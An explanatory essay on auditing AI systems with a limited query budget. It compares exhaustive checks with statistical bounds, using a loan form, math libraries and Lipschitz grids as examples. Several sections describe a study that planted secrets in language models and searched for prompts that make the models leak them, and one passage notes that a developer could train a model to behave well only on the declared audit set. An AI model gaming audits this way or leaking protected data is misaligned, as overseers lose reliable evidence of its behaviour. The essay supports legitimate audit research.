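# Auditing an AI system with a limited number of queries: exhaustive checks, statistical bounds and what each one proves

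## What an auditor with a limited number of queries is trying to establish

An audit of an AI system checks whether the system follows a stated rule, which may come from a statute, an industry standard or the developer's own promises to customers. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, list seven legal texts that call for such audits, including the European Union's AI Act and a New York City law on software that screens job applicants. What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on how much of the system she can see, and developers tend to show her little because they treat their code and training data as trade secrets.

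An auditor often has only black-box access, meaning that she can send inputs to the system and read its outputs but cannot see its code, internal states or weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training). Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts. Queries do have an advantage over information about training data and methods, because they test the system that customers will encounter. The same data can yield many different models, so knowing how a system was trained doesn't establish how it behaves. However, the auditor can send only a limited number of queries.

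### A loan form with 5,760 possible inputs

A hypothetical online loan form asks applicants six multiple-choice questions, with 3, 4, 5, 2, 6 and 8 options. The lender's system replies with a refusal or with an offer at some interest rate. The law caps the rate, and the auditor wants to know whether the system ever quotes one above the cap. A violation is an output that breaks the rule, here an illegal quote. A witness is an input on which the auditor saw the system produce a violation.

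The input space is the set of all inputs that the system accepts, and N is its size when it is finite. For the loan form, N = 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 6 × 8 = 5,760. The query budget B is the number of queries the auditor can send. With B = 10,000, she can submit every possible form and have 4,240 queries left.

Now the lender adds a field for yearly income, in whole euros from 0 to 100,000. The field has 100,001 possible values, so N rises to 576,005,760. Nothing else about the system or the rule has changed, but the budget that was enough to check every possible form now covers about 0.0017% of them, or one in 57,600.

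She can claim less by narrowing the declared domain, which is the part of the input space that her claim covers. If she declares only the forms with an income of exactly 30,000 euros, she is back to 5,760 inputs and can query them all, but she learns nothing certain about an applicant who earns 30,001. Feng and Stiller (2026), in the preprint *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, made a similar choice for language models, which accept almost any text. They planted fictitious secrets in the models and studied which prompts would reveal them. Their declared domain was the 4,096 prompts (8 × 8 × 8 × 8) that can be built from eight choices for each of four components, such as the role assigned to the model and the form of answer requested.

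An auditor needs to define the rule as carefully as the domain. Feng and Stiller counted a reply as a leak if it contained the full 16-character secret, either in plain text after a program had removed spaces and punctuation, or in base64, a common text encoding. A program can apply that test to every reply in the same way, but it would miss some leaks, such as a reply that gave the secret backwards.

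Some rules do not fit this scheme. Statistical parity requires a system to approve applicants from two groups at nearly equal rates. No single approval or refusal breaks it, so it has no witness in the sense used here, and an auditor can only estimate the gap between the groups' approval rates. The choice between checking everything and sampling arises most sharply for rules that one reply can break, such as the loan form's interest cap.

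### Where the budget comes from

Price and speed are the most obvious limits. *CAFÉ* (2025) notes that an auditor can often reach a deployed model only through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) that is rate-limited or billed per call. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which compares five commercial services for screening hateful text, reports rate limits of 1 to 25 queries a second. At one query a second, 10,000 queries take under three hours. The loan form with the income field would take more than eighteen years at that rate, and about nine months at 25 a second.

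An auditor of a large language model can run out of money well before running out of time. *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for customers of its Claude models, lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers, and limits of 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the tier and the model. At 1,000 requests a minute, 10,000 requests take ten minutes, but an auditor on the lowest tier who sends them all within a month can spend an average of at most five cents on each. The auditor also has to spread the requests out, because Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, in which case a short burst triggers errors. Anthropic separately limits how fast a customer's usage may grow.

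In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) expect the auditor and the platform to agree on a query budget before a formal audit begins. The platform has a reason to keep the budget low, because an auditor with enough queries can reconstruct the model. Cen and Alur point out that if a system always gives the same answer to the same input, querying every input once recovers its behaviour exactly. An auditor who has submitted all 5,760 loan forms therefore has a complete copy of what the lender's system does. The trade-secret objection is thus strongest against an exhaustive audit, the only kind that checks every input. Privacy law can also limit the number of queries. In the preprint *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) list the European duty to process no more personal data than necessary among the constraints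 on comprehensive audits, along with cost and rate limits.

An auditor who works without an agreement also cannot count on B in advance, because the platform may block her. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues observe in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing* that sending too few queries makes analysis impossible, while sending large bursts risks a block. Platforms may also block auditors as a matter of policy. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often obstruct safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* reports on a paper that mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research.

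### Three claims about violations

Once the system, the declared domain, the rule and the budget are fixed, the auditor might be trying to establish any of these:

- a violation exists somewhere in the declared domain;
- no violation exists anywhere in the declared domain;
- violations occur at a rate no higher than some stated figure, say 0.1%.

Feng and Stiller insist that finding a witness, bounding a rate and certifying a whole domain answer distinct questions. People easily confuse them, because "we tested it and found nothing" sounds like evidence both that the rate is low and that the whole domain is safe. Working practice reflects part of this distinction. Hartmann and colleagues separate red teaming, in which testers look for bad behaviour without estimating how common it is, from auditing, which they define as estimating some stated property of the system.

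Unlike the other two claims, a claim about a rate has meaning only for a stated distribution of inputs. The violation rate, p, is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution produces a violation. Suppose the lender's system quotes an illegal rate whenever an applicant gives one particular combination of answers to the first five questions, whatever the answer to the sixth. Eight of the 5,760 forms then produce violations. If the auditor picks forms with equal probability, p is 8/5,760, or about 0.14%. If 2% of real applicants give those five answers, the violation rate among real applicants is 2%, about fourteen times as high. The test distribution is the one from which the auditor draws her inputs, and the deployment distribution is the one the system meets in use. Cen and Alur regard the choice of inputs as a key challenge of black-box auditing, particularly when the population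 of interest is hard to define.

A single example is enough to prove that a violation exists. If the auditor submits a form and receives a quote above the cap, she has that proof, whether she found the form by chance, by clever search or through a tip from a former employee. The proof stands no matter how many other forms receive quotes within the cap.

Good replies to some inputs do not prove that the system replies well to all of them. Kang and Kim (2026), in the preprint *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain this using two kinds of logical statement. A $\Sigma_1$ statement is a claim that something exists which passes a mechanical check, and a single instance confirms it. A $\Pi_1$ statement is a claim that every case passes, and when there are infinitely many cases, no finite list of passed tests confirms it. Kang and Kim are writing about computer programs with infinitely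 many possible inputs. The loan form has a finite number, so an auditor could settle the question by checking them all, but a partial check still cannot prove that every case passes. Godinot and colleagues write that an auditor looking for misconduct must witness it to prove it, and would have to probe the entire input space to prove its absence.

Suppose exactly one of the 5,760 forms produces an illegal quote, and the auditor submits 1,000 different forms chosen at random. She misses the bad one with probability 4,760/5,760, or about 83%. If she misses it, she has what auditors call a clean sample, a set of queries in which she saw no violation, even though a violation exists.

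A thousand good replies support an upper limit on p, with a stated chance of error, if the auditor drew the forms at random from the test distribution. That limit depends on the random draw as much as on the number of replies. If the lender selected the forms, the replies carry no statistical guarantee about the forms it left out. A system can also meet a ceiling on the rate of violations while failing a demand for none. If all 5,760 forms are equally likely, one bad form is a rate of about 0.017%, well below a ceiling of 0.1%.

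### Systems that do not always give the same answer

If the lender's system is deterministic, as assumed so far, it always gives the same reply to the same form, so an auditor needs only one query to learn its reply to that form. But language models often pick each word or word fragment partly at random, so identical queries can get different replies.

If a system's output can vary between calls on the same input, each input has its own probability of a violation. Suppose one loan form draws an illegal quote on one call in a thousand. An auditor who submits all 5,760 forms once will probably see no violation, and her 4,240 spare queries are too few to submit them all again. The claim she is testing also has to change. Feng and Stiller certify that the probability of a violation is at or below a stated threshold on every input, rather than that no input produces a violation. A single observed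 violation shows only that the probability on that input is above zero, so the system may still satisfy the certificate.

An auditor also can't safely assume that a model will always give the same output to the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off. Feng and Stiller had the model always take the most likely continuation and ran all 4,096 prompts on 48 pairs of a model and a planted secret, once in batches of eight and once one at a time. The verdict on a single prompt differed between the two runs in 342 of 196,608 cases. For one pair, the overall verdict changed too, because the only prompt that leaked in the batched run did not leak when sent alone. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every output exactly. Such differences are rare, but one leaking prompt is enough to disprove a claim that no prompt leaks, and an outside auditor usually can't control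 how a provider batches her queries with those of other customers.

The provider may also replace the model. Godinot and colleagues assume that the platform commits to each answer and will repeat it if the auditor asks again. Their earlier *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing* relaxes that assumption because platforms retrain their models, which changes some answers.

### Three ways to spend the budget, and two disputes

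An auditor can define a domain small enough to query in full, as Feng and Stiller did with their 4,096 prompts. She can also test a sample and put an upper bound on the system's failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026) defend this approach in the preprint *Bounding the Black Box*, where a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, and a statistical test computes the bound. Or she can ask for more than query access, because some violations depend on hidden conditions too rare to be found within the query budget. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that black-box testing cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one in such cases.

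These views overlap. Feng and Stiller accept that a finite sample supports a statistical statement. Cen and Alur think black-box access is sufficient for many purposes, but would add other kinds of access where it has blind spots. They still disagree on two questions.

An auditor who finds no violations in B queries can always report that result. How she drew her inputs determines whether she can also state an upper bound on the violation rate. The bound's relevance to the system's users depends on how closely the test distribution resembles the deployment distribution.

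Another question is whether an auditor can measure violations too rare to appear in the sample. If one input in a million produces a violation and the query budget B is 10,000, about 99 audits in 100 will find no violations. Some methods try to estimate such rare violations by using more information than the verdict on each reply. Levy and Perl rely on a procedure called RoMA, which takes the confidence scores that a classifier returns with its answers, transforms them if necessary to fit a bell curve, and uses the curve to calculate how often a failure should occur. The calculation can give a rate far below one in 10,000, but the estimate is valid only if the curve still holds in the range where the auditor has observed no scores.

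## The case for checking every input in a declared set

Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Defenders of exhaustive checks argue that an auditor can still show that a system has no violations on a declared set of inputs, if the set is small enough for her to query every input in it.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

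According to its documentation, a machine installed at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. Each integer has 2²⁷ possible values (about 134 million), so there are 2⁵⁴ pairs to test (about 18 million billion). Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, testing every pair would take about 11,400 years, which is consistent with Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000.

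Dijkstra argued that all of those multiplications must be right, even though the circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer who writes "the product" of two numbers relies on the circuit to multiply whatever numbers turn up. Similarly, a low average rate of illegal quotes doesn't help a loan applicant who receives one.

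Dijkstra also pointed out that small doubts about individual components compound in a large program. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. A program with 1,000 components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct throughout.

Dijkstra warned that engineers who treat the multiplier as a black box can test only a sample of factor pairs and could miss whole classes of critical cases. He proposed reasoning from the multiplier's internal structure instead, which an auditor with black-box access can't do. But he objected to trying every case only because it would take too long, and that depends on the number of cases and the speed of the machine. A computer that checks a billion products a second would get through all 2⁵⁴ pairs in about 208 days. The 5,760 loan forms take 96 minutes at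 one query a second. If the auditor checks every case and finds no violations, she has shown that there are none in the declared set.

### Why a careful auditor cannot stop early

Feng and Stiller give a short proof that an auditor can't skip any input in the declared set if the system is deterministic and she must be right about every system she might face.

Suppose an auditor follows a fixed procedure with no random choices and has queried fewer than N inputs, all with clean replies. At least one input, x, remains unqueried. A system that never breaks the rule would give these replies, and so would one that differs from it only by committing a violation at x. If she stops and declares the system safe, she is wrong about the second, and if she declares it unsafe, she is wrong about the first. She therefore has to query all N inputs before she can return a verdict of "safe" that is always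 right. The loan form has 5,760 possible inputs, so 5,759 clean replies are not enough. She can stop early only when she finds a violation.

Choosing each query based on earlier replies does not help the auditor. Suppose we change a safe system's reply at one input, picked uniformly at random, so that it breaks the rule there. Until the auditor reaches that input, she sees the same replies as she would from the safe system, so she sends the same queries. The queries she would send to the safe system form a fixed list of at most B inputs, so the chance that the list includes the altered input is at most B/N. With 1,000 queries and 5,760 forms, this bound is about 17%.

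Choosing inputs at random does not help either. If the auditor tosses coins to decide what to ask, each sequence of tosses gives her a list of at most B inputs. Each list contains the altered input with probability at most B/N, so the average over all lists is also at most B/N. Every strategy therefore has at least one input where it would miss a lone violation with probability at least 1 − B/N. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of detecting a single violation wherever it lies must query at least 95% of the domain, or 5,472 of the 5,760 forms, so accepting a 5% risk of missing it saves her at most 5% of the queries.

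The argument is weakest in requiring the auditor to be right about every possible system, because real systems have patterns. If she knew that the lender's interest rate never falls as the loan gets bigger, she could check only the largest loan for each combination of the other answers. But she would have to learn this from something other than her queries, because a thousand replies that fit the pattern don't prove that the next one will. Isolated violations also occur outside proofs. In Feng and Stiller's experiment with language models, described below, four targets leaked their secret on exactly one prompt out of 4,096.

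### The chance of missing several violations

A random sample is more likely to catch a system that breaks the rule on more than one input than a system that breaks it on only one. Let w be the number of inputs that produce violations, and suppose the auditor samples B inputs at random without replacement, so that every set of B different inputs is equally likely.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The auditor could draw any of C(N, B) sets. A set gives a clean sample only if all its members come from the N − w inputs that behave well, and there are C(N − w, B) such sets. Hence

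chance of a clean sample = C(N − w, B) / C(N, B).

If B is larger than N − w, the sample must include a violation, so the chance of missing every violation is zero. For a single violation the formula reduces to 1 − B/N, so no strategy does better than a uniform random sample when the violation is placed at random.

For larger w, the same number is easier to compute as a product of w fractions: (N − B)/N, then (N − B − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Each fraction is the chance that one more violating input falls outside the sample, given that the earlier ones did. If eight of the 5,760 loan forms draw illegal quotes and the auditor tries 1,000, the fractions run from 4,760/5,760 down to 4,753/5,753, and the chance of missing all eight is about 22%, compared with 83% when there was one bad form.

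The auditor can also run the calculation in reverse to find how many violations could remain after a clean sample. Feng and Stiller did this for a sample of 256 from 4,096 prompts. If 46 prompts leak, the sample comes out clean 5.05% of the time, and if 47 leak, 4.73% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 46 leaking prompts, or 1.12% of the domain. (With independent draws, which can repeat a prompt, the bound is 47.) Finding no leaks in 256 random prompts therefore does not rule out 46 prompts that would each reveal the secret to anyone who typed them.

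### The planted-secret experiment

Feng and Stiller's September 2026 preprint measures how much such samples miss when the full answer is known. They fine-tuned (trained further) two publicly available language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have roughly 8 and 32 billion weights. The fine-tuning planted the secrets, each attached to a project name, and taught the models to refuse certain requests. Each model had three versions, with increasing amounts of refusal training. Each of the six versions contained eight secrets, and counting each secret in each version as one target gives 48 targets.

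The two researchers sent each target all 4,096 prompts in the declared set, one at a time, and recorded every reply. Of the 48 targets, 30 leaked on at least one prompt and the other 18 did not leak on any. As a control, they ran the same check on 16 targets built from the original models, which had never seen the secrets, and none leaked.

The 30 leaking targets each had between 1 and 722 leaking prompts. These counts let Feng and Stiller compute exactly what a smaller audit would have missed. A uniform sample of 256 prompts from each target finds no leak in an expected 12.32 of the 30 targets, or 41.06%. Of those 12.32 expected misses, 10.46 come from 13 targets with seven or fewer leaking prompts.

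| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 63.6% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 569 |

The B/N limit gives 3,892 prompts, since 95% of 4,096 is 3,891.2. An auditor willing to send that many needs only another 204 to check the whole set and be certain about it.

The results for the larger model suggest that safety training can make sampling less useful. All eight of its secrets leaked in both the version with the least refusal training and the version with the most, but the total number of leaking prompts fell from 1,084 to 141. The chance that a sample of 256 prompts would miss a leaking secret therefore rose from 28% to 53%. This comparison rests on eight secrets and a single training seed, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a sample with no leaks is least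 informative for the models with the most safety training.

### Letting earlier hits guide the search

An auditor who had found a leak would not normally keep choosing prompts at random. Feng and Stiller tested a rule that used earlier leaks to choose the next prompt. For each choice in each of the four prompt components, it kept a running score of how often prompts with that choice had leaked, then selected the unused prompt with the highest total. They compared it with a rule that spread its selections evenly over the choices and ignored the replies.

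After 256 selections, the guided rule had found 27.55% of a target's leaking prompts on average, against 5.05% for the even-spread rule and an expected 6.25% for uniform sampling. Yet the guided and even-spread rules both missed 43.33% of the leaking targets entirely, or 13 of the 30. That is slightly worse than the 41.06% expected from uniform sampling. (The figures for the two rules are middle values from ten runs, which differed only in how the rules broke ties.)

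Until its first hit, the guided rule had only clean replies to work from, so for a given tie-breaking sequence it tried the prompts in the same order on every target. The first hit was enough to detect the target, so later hits could raise the count of leaking prompts but not the count of leaking targets. The exact tie between the two rules matters less, because it depends on how one averages. If the two models count equally, the guided rule misses 42.55% and the even-spread rule 38.20%. Feng and Stiller also reset the scores for each new target, so their result doesn't rule out gains from applying what was learned on one target to the next.

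Feedback more detailed than a simple hit or miss might help more. In a separate experiment on a wider group of models, Feng and Stiller used a program that rewrote its own prompts and favoured those whose replies contained longer fragments of the secret. On average, it had failed to recover 82% of secrets after 16 queries and 51% after 256. Scoring replies this way requires knowing the secret in advance, and a real auditor often wouldn't know it. On 30 targets that also had complete checks, the program failed to recover 15 secrets within 256 queries, and 10 of those 15 targets leaked in the complete checks. The program used different prompts from the complete checks, so the failures can't all be attributed to having too few queries.

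### Complete checks in practice

Programmers who write mathematical functions routinely check them on every possible input. Computers commonly store fractional numbers in a 32-bit format, which has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible patterns. These patterns are all the possible inputs to a function that takes one such number, such as a sine or an exponential. The test code of the programming language Rust includes a run through every 32-bit pattern, which takes about an hour. The *expf test* in LLVM, a large compiler project, covers the full range of the 32-bit exponential function under all the rounding modes, which are the rules for choosing a nearby storable number when the exact answer doesn't fit.

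These checks have exposed errors in software that people had trusted for years. *RLIBM-32* (2021) presents ten functions that return the correctly rounded answer for every 32-bit input. It also reports that several functions in the existing libraries glibc and MetaLibm were wrong on several million inputs.

What a tester can claim also depends on whether the check was complete. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* compares the largest errors made by many libraries. For 32-bit functions of one variable, the search covered every input, so no error exceeds the largest one found. For functions of two variables, or for larger formats, a program could only search some inputs for large errors, so the largest one it found is a lower limit on the worst error. Zimmermann (2026), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, announced an update to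 the comparison this August and noted that the GNU and LLVM libraries now have more correctly rounded functions.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did the same with small neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to name the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Treating each network as a black box, they ran it on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs to get its exact accuracy. The average was 99.92%, which leaves roughly 13,000 wrong answers per network. They stopped at four integers because that was the longest input for which a complete run was feasible.

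Gross and colleagues also looked inside the networks, Dijkstra's remedy, and worked out how they computed their answers. This let them prove a minimum accuracy with about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ the complete run needed. But the accuracy they could guarantee dropped to 95.31% on average, because in the shorter proofs they had to assume the worst about whatever they had not explained. The complete run needs no explanation of the network, so an auditor who sees only replies can still use it.

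Checking every input to a deterministic system, rather than a sample, also lets an auditor calculate the exact violation rate for any distribution of inputs over the declared set, including one that a regulator proposes only after the audit. If no input produces a violation, the rate is zero for every such distribution. Nobody has to trust that the auditor chose inputs at random, because she tested all of them.

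### How far a complete check reaches

The guarantee covers only the declared set, even when the next case looks almost identical. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) tested its functions on all 4 billion 32-bit inputs under four rounding modes, and also covers shorter formats. It found that CORE-MATH's library for 32-bit numbers and glibc's library for longer numbers both gave wrong sines for more than 200 million inputs in a 31-bit format. A library can be right for every number in the format it was checked on and still give wrong results when they are shortened by one bit, because the results are rounded twice. For example, 3.48 rounded to one decimal place is 3.5, which then rounds to 4, though the nearest whole number to 3.48 is 3.

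Feng and Stiller's experiment shows a similar problem in language models. Only one target's verdict depended on batching. The batched check counted it among 31 leaking targets, while the single-prompt check found the other 30 and counted it as safe. That target gave 4,096 clean replies in the single-prompt check, but the program that rewrote its own prompts recovered its secret with other prompts within 256 queries.

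The single-prompt verdict was correct that no prompt in the declared set made the model leak its secret when sent alone. But Feng and Stiller repeated the run only in the same order, so they did not test whether a prompt's place in the sequence affects the reply. They also did not measure how many of the other 17 targets with no leaks still held their secrets. An auditor publishing such a verdict would have to state the list of prompts, the test for a leak and how the model was run. A customer who hears only that "the model passed a complete check" may reasonably think that it keeps the secret, which was false for this target.

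If the developer learns the declared set before the audit, it can train the model to behave well on those inputs without changing its behavior on others. The auditor can keep the set private until she starts, but the audit requires her to send every input in it to the developer's system, so she may need a new set for the next version.

Exhaustive checks are most useful when the declared set contains all the inputs that matter, as with a form made entirely of multiple-choice questions. They quickly become impractical as inputs get longer. At the speed of the Rust test, which takes an hour for 32-bit numbers, a complete run over 64-bit numbers would take about 490,000 years.

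## Why large, continuous and randomised systems cannot be checked exhaustively

A form with k yes/no questions has 2^k possible inputs, so each new question doubles the number of queries a complete check needs. An auditor with 10,000 queries can check every input to a form with 13 questions (8,192 inputs) but not one with 14 (16,384). Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe a panel with 34 on/off switches. It has about 17 billion settings, and trying them all at one a second would take about 544 years.

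The number of possible inputs grows faster for text, because each position offers thousands of choices instead of two. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A program that had sent a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and excluding those would still leave too many to check. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and the same program would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

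Many models also accept images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, about the size of an icon, has 784 pixels. With 256 possible shades per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images, and about 10¹⁹⁸² ways to pair one with a 20-token prompt. Conversations also increase the number of possible inputs, because a model's reply can depend on everything the user has written so far. There are about 10²⁸² possible conversations with three 20-token user messages, even if the model is deterministic and its replies add no variation.

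### What happens between the queries

A continuous input, such as a temperature or a distance, has infinitely many possible values. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) explains that however many inputs a program tries when searching for the lowest value of a function, the function could be far lower at one it hasn't tried. Similarly, an auditor who sees legal quotes for loans of 10,000 and 10,001 euros can't be sure that the quote for 10,000.50 euros would be legal.

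Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of inputs is finite in practice, but there are usually still too many to check, as with 64-bit numbers. The auditor has to assume something about the system to conclude anything about the inputs she skips.

A common assumption is that similar inputs get similar outputs. A system satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose a lender quotes an interest rate based on income, savings and loan size, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the distance between two applications is the largest difference in any one figure, and L is 10 percentage points, then changing each figure by at most 0.1 changes the quote by at most one percentage point.

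The auditor can divide each scale into five equal parts and query every combination of the midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. That takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 queries, and every possible application lies within 0.1 of one of them on every scale. If all 125 quotes are 19% or lower, no applicant can receive a quote above 20%.

More generally, suppose there are d inputs and every score on the grid is at least m below the limit. Each query then vouches for all points within a distance of m/L, which form a cell 2m/L wide. The auditor needs L/2m cells along each edge of the cube, rounded up to a whole number, and so (L/2m)^d queries in total. With L = 10, the totals are:

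| Margin below the cap (m) | L/2m | Queries for 3 inputs | Queries for 10 inputs | Queries for 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 points | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | about 10²³⁶ |
| 1 point | 5 | 125 | about 9.8 million | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| 0.5 points | 10 | 1,000 | 10 billion | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

In the worst case, no other choice of queries does better than the grid. Take the 125 applications in which every figure is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Any two of them are at least 0.25 apart, so a single query can lie within 0.1 of only one. After 124 queries, at least one application still has no query within 0.1 of it. If every quote so far was exactly 19%, the system may quote 19% to everyone, or its quotes may rise to just over 20% around that application without violating the Lipschitz condition. This is the continuous version of the argument that an auditor of a finite domain can't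 skip any input. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) uses a similar bump in a function to prove that the best worst-case method is essentially a grid search, which needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The worst case is when quotes are close to the cap everywhere. If the quote at the centre of the cube is 15% or lower, one query is enough, whether there are three inputs or 784. An auditor can therefore use large cells where quotes are low and small cells only where quotes approach the cap. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) studied how many evaluations it takes to find a function's maximum and certify the answer to a given accuracy. They found that regions where the function is far below its maximum add little to the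 total.

All of these guarantees require the auditor to know L, and she can't establish it from queries alone. Two quotes that differ by three points for applications 0.1 apart prove that L is at least 30, but no set of replies proves that L is at most 30, because the quotes could rise and fall steeply between the points she tried. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses a similar argument in a proof, which runs a search algorithm on a function that is zero everywhere and then adds a peak inside a small cube that the algorithm is unlikely to have queried. The new function is still Lipschitz, but the algorithm had no way to learn its constant from the queries it made.

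If the auditor assumes that L is 10 and it is really 20, all 125 quotes can be 19% or lower while some applicants are quoted 21%. No finite L is valid if the rate jumps, as it does when a lender adds five percentage points for anyone whose savings fall below some amount.

The grid method also needs a numerical score. If the system replies only "approved" or "refused", the auditor can't tell how close an application was to getting the other answer, so she has no margin m to put into the formula. A Lipschitz condition on the yes/no answer itself doesn't help, because an answer that changes anywhere in the cube has to jump. The condition therefore holds only if every application gets the same answer, which is usually what the auditor is trying to find out.

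### Cut-offs and monotonic rules

The auditor may need far fewer queries if she knows more about the shape of the rule. Suppose that, for any given answers to the loan form's six multiple-choice questions, the system quotes illegal rates to everyone below some income and legal rates to everyone else. The income field runs from 0 to 100,000 euros, and she can find the cut-off by bisection, starting at 50,000. If the quote is legal she tries 25,000 next, and if it is illegal she tries 75,000. Each reply halves the remaining range, so 17 queries are enough to locate the cut-off exactly for that set of answers.

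On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, bisection finds a cut-off to within a distance e in about log₂(1/e) queries, so a precision of one in a million takes 20 queries. Running the 17-query search for each of the 5,760 combinations of answers would take 97,920 queries. At one query a second, that is about 27 hours, compared with more than eighteen years to test every possible form.

However, bisection can miss violations if there is more than one cut-off. Suppose the system also overcharges applicants who earn between 70,000 and 71,000 euros. After a legal quote at 50,000, the auditor stops testing higher incomes, so she never finds the second group.

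An auditor who only wants to know whether any illegal quotes exist can skip the search. If the rate never rises as income rises, she can query each combination of the other answers with income set to zero. If all 5,760 of those quotes are legal, the quotes for all 576 million forms are too.

A rule that is monotonic in two quantities also takes few queries to map. Suppose the rate never rises with income or with years in a job, and the auditor wants to fill in a table with 100 levels of each. She starts at the lowest income and the longest time in a job. If the quote is legal, so are the quotes for all higher incomes with the same time in a job. If it is illegal, so are the quotes for all shorter times at the same income. Each query lets her cross off a whole row or column, so she needs at most 199 queries for all 10,000 cells.

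A lender could break the assumption for ordinary reasons. If it offered a subsidised rate to people earning under 10,000 euros, the quotes at zero income would be legal even if applicants earning 12,000 euros received illegal ones.

### Knowing what kind of model it is

Sometimes the auditor knows the type of model but not its details. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses audits that test whether changing one feature, such as an applicant's postcode, can change a decision. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves the applicant if the total passes a threshold. Postcode matters if its weight isn't zero. The auditor can learn such a classifier to within an error ε with a number of queries proportional to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles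 the number of queries, whereas it would square the number needed to check every point on a grid.

If income and savings were the only features, the auditor could use bisection to find the income at which approvals begin, once for applicants with no savings and once for those with the most. About 20 queries would locate both points to within a thousandth of the income scale. If the boundary between approvals and rejections is straight, the line through these points would predict nearly every other decision. But if the lender ignores savings above a certain amount, the boundary bends. The line would still fit both measured points but give wrong predictions for some applicants between them.

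Yadav and colleagues also describe a strategy for any finite family of models. The auditor lists every model consistent with the replies so far, picks the query that will rule out the most, and stops when the property she is auditing is the same for all the remaining models. This works because the true model always stays on the list. If the family never included the true model, the auditor can reach the wrong answer. Even if the family did include it, the owner may change the model after the audit.

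*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) objects that an auditor working through an API often doesn't know the type of model. It also shows that a small error in reconstructing the model can cause a large error in the audit. Suppose an auditor estimates the difference in approval rates between two groups using a copy of the model that is wrong about 1% of applicants. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants and contains all the mistakes, her estimate can be off by as much as 20 percentage points.

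An alternative method works without a known model family. For a system with yes/no features, it expresses the model as a sum of terms, each depending on a subset of the features, and estimates the largest terms. This suits properties that are averages over many inputs, such as group fairness, but not finding an isolated violation. With 20 yes/no features and all inputs equally likely, changing the decision on one input changes each term's coefficient by at most about two millionths.

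An auditor who can read a model's weights may be able to prove what structure it has. Feng and Stiller considered simplified language models in which only the final layer combines information from distant parts of the prompt. Under some further restrictions, a program that reads the weights can certify every prompt in a domain without trying each one, in time that stays manageable as the model grows. With two such layers, the problem becomes co-NP-complete, so even with full access to the weights, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

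### Testing every combination of a few factors

Kuhn and colleagues report that most failures in the systems they studied depended on only one or two input values, an observation software testers often rely on. In a NASA database, 67% of the failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still reports that it has seen no failure involving more than six factors.

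If that pattern holds, a tester can use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of t factors. For the panel with 34 switches, 33 tests cover all combinations of any three switches and 85 cover all combinations of any four, while testing every setting would take 17 billion. So few tests are enough because each one covers a combination for all 5,984 groups of three switches at once.

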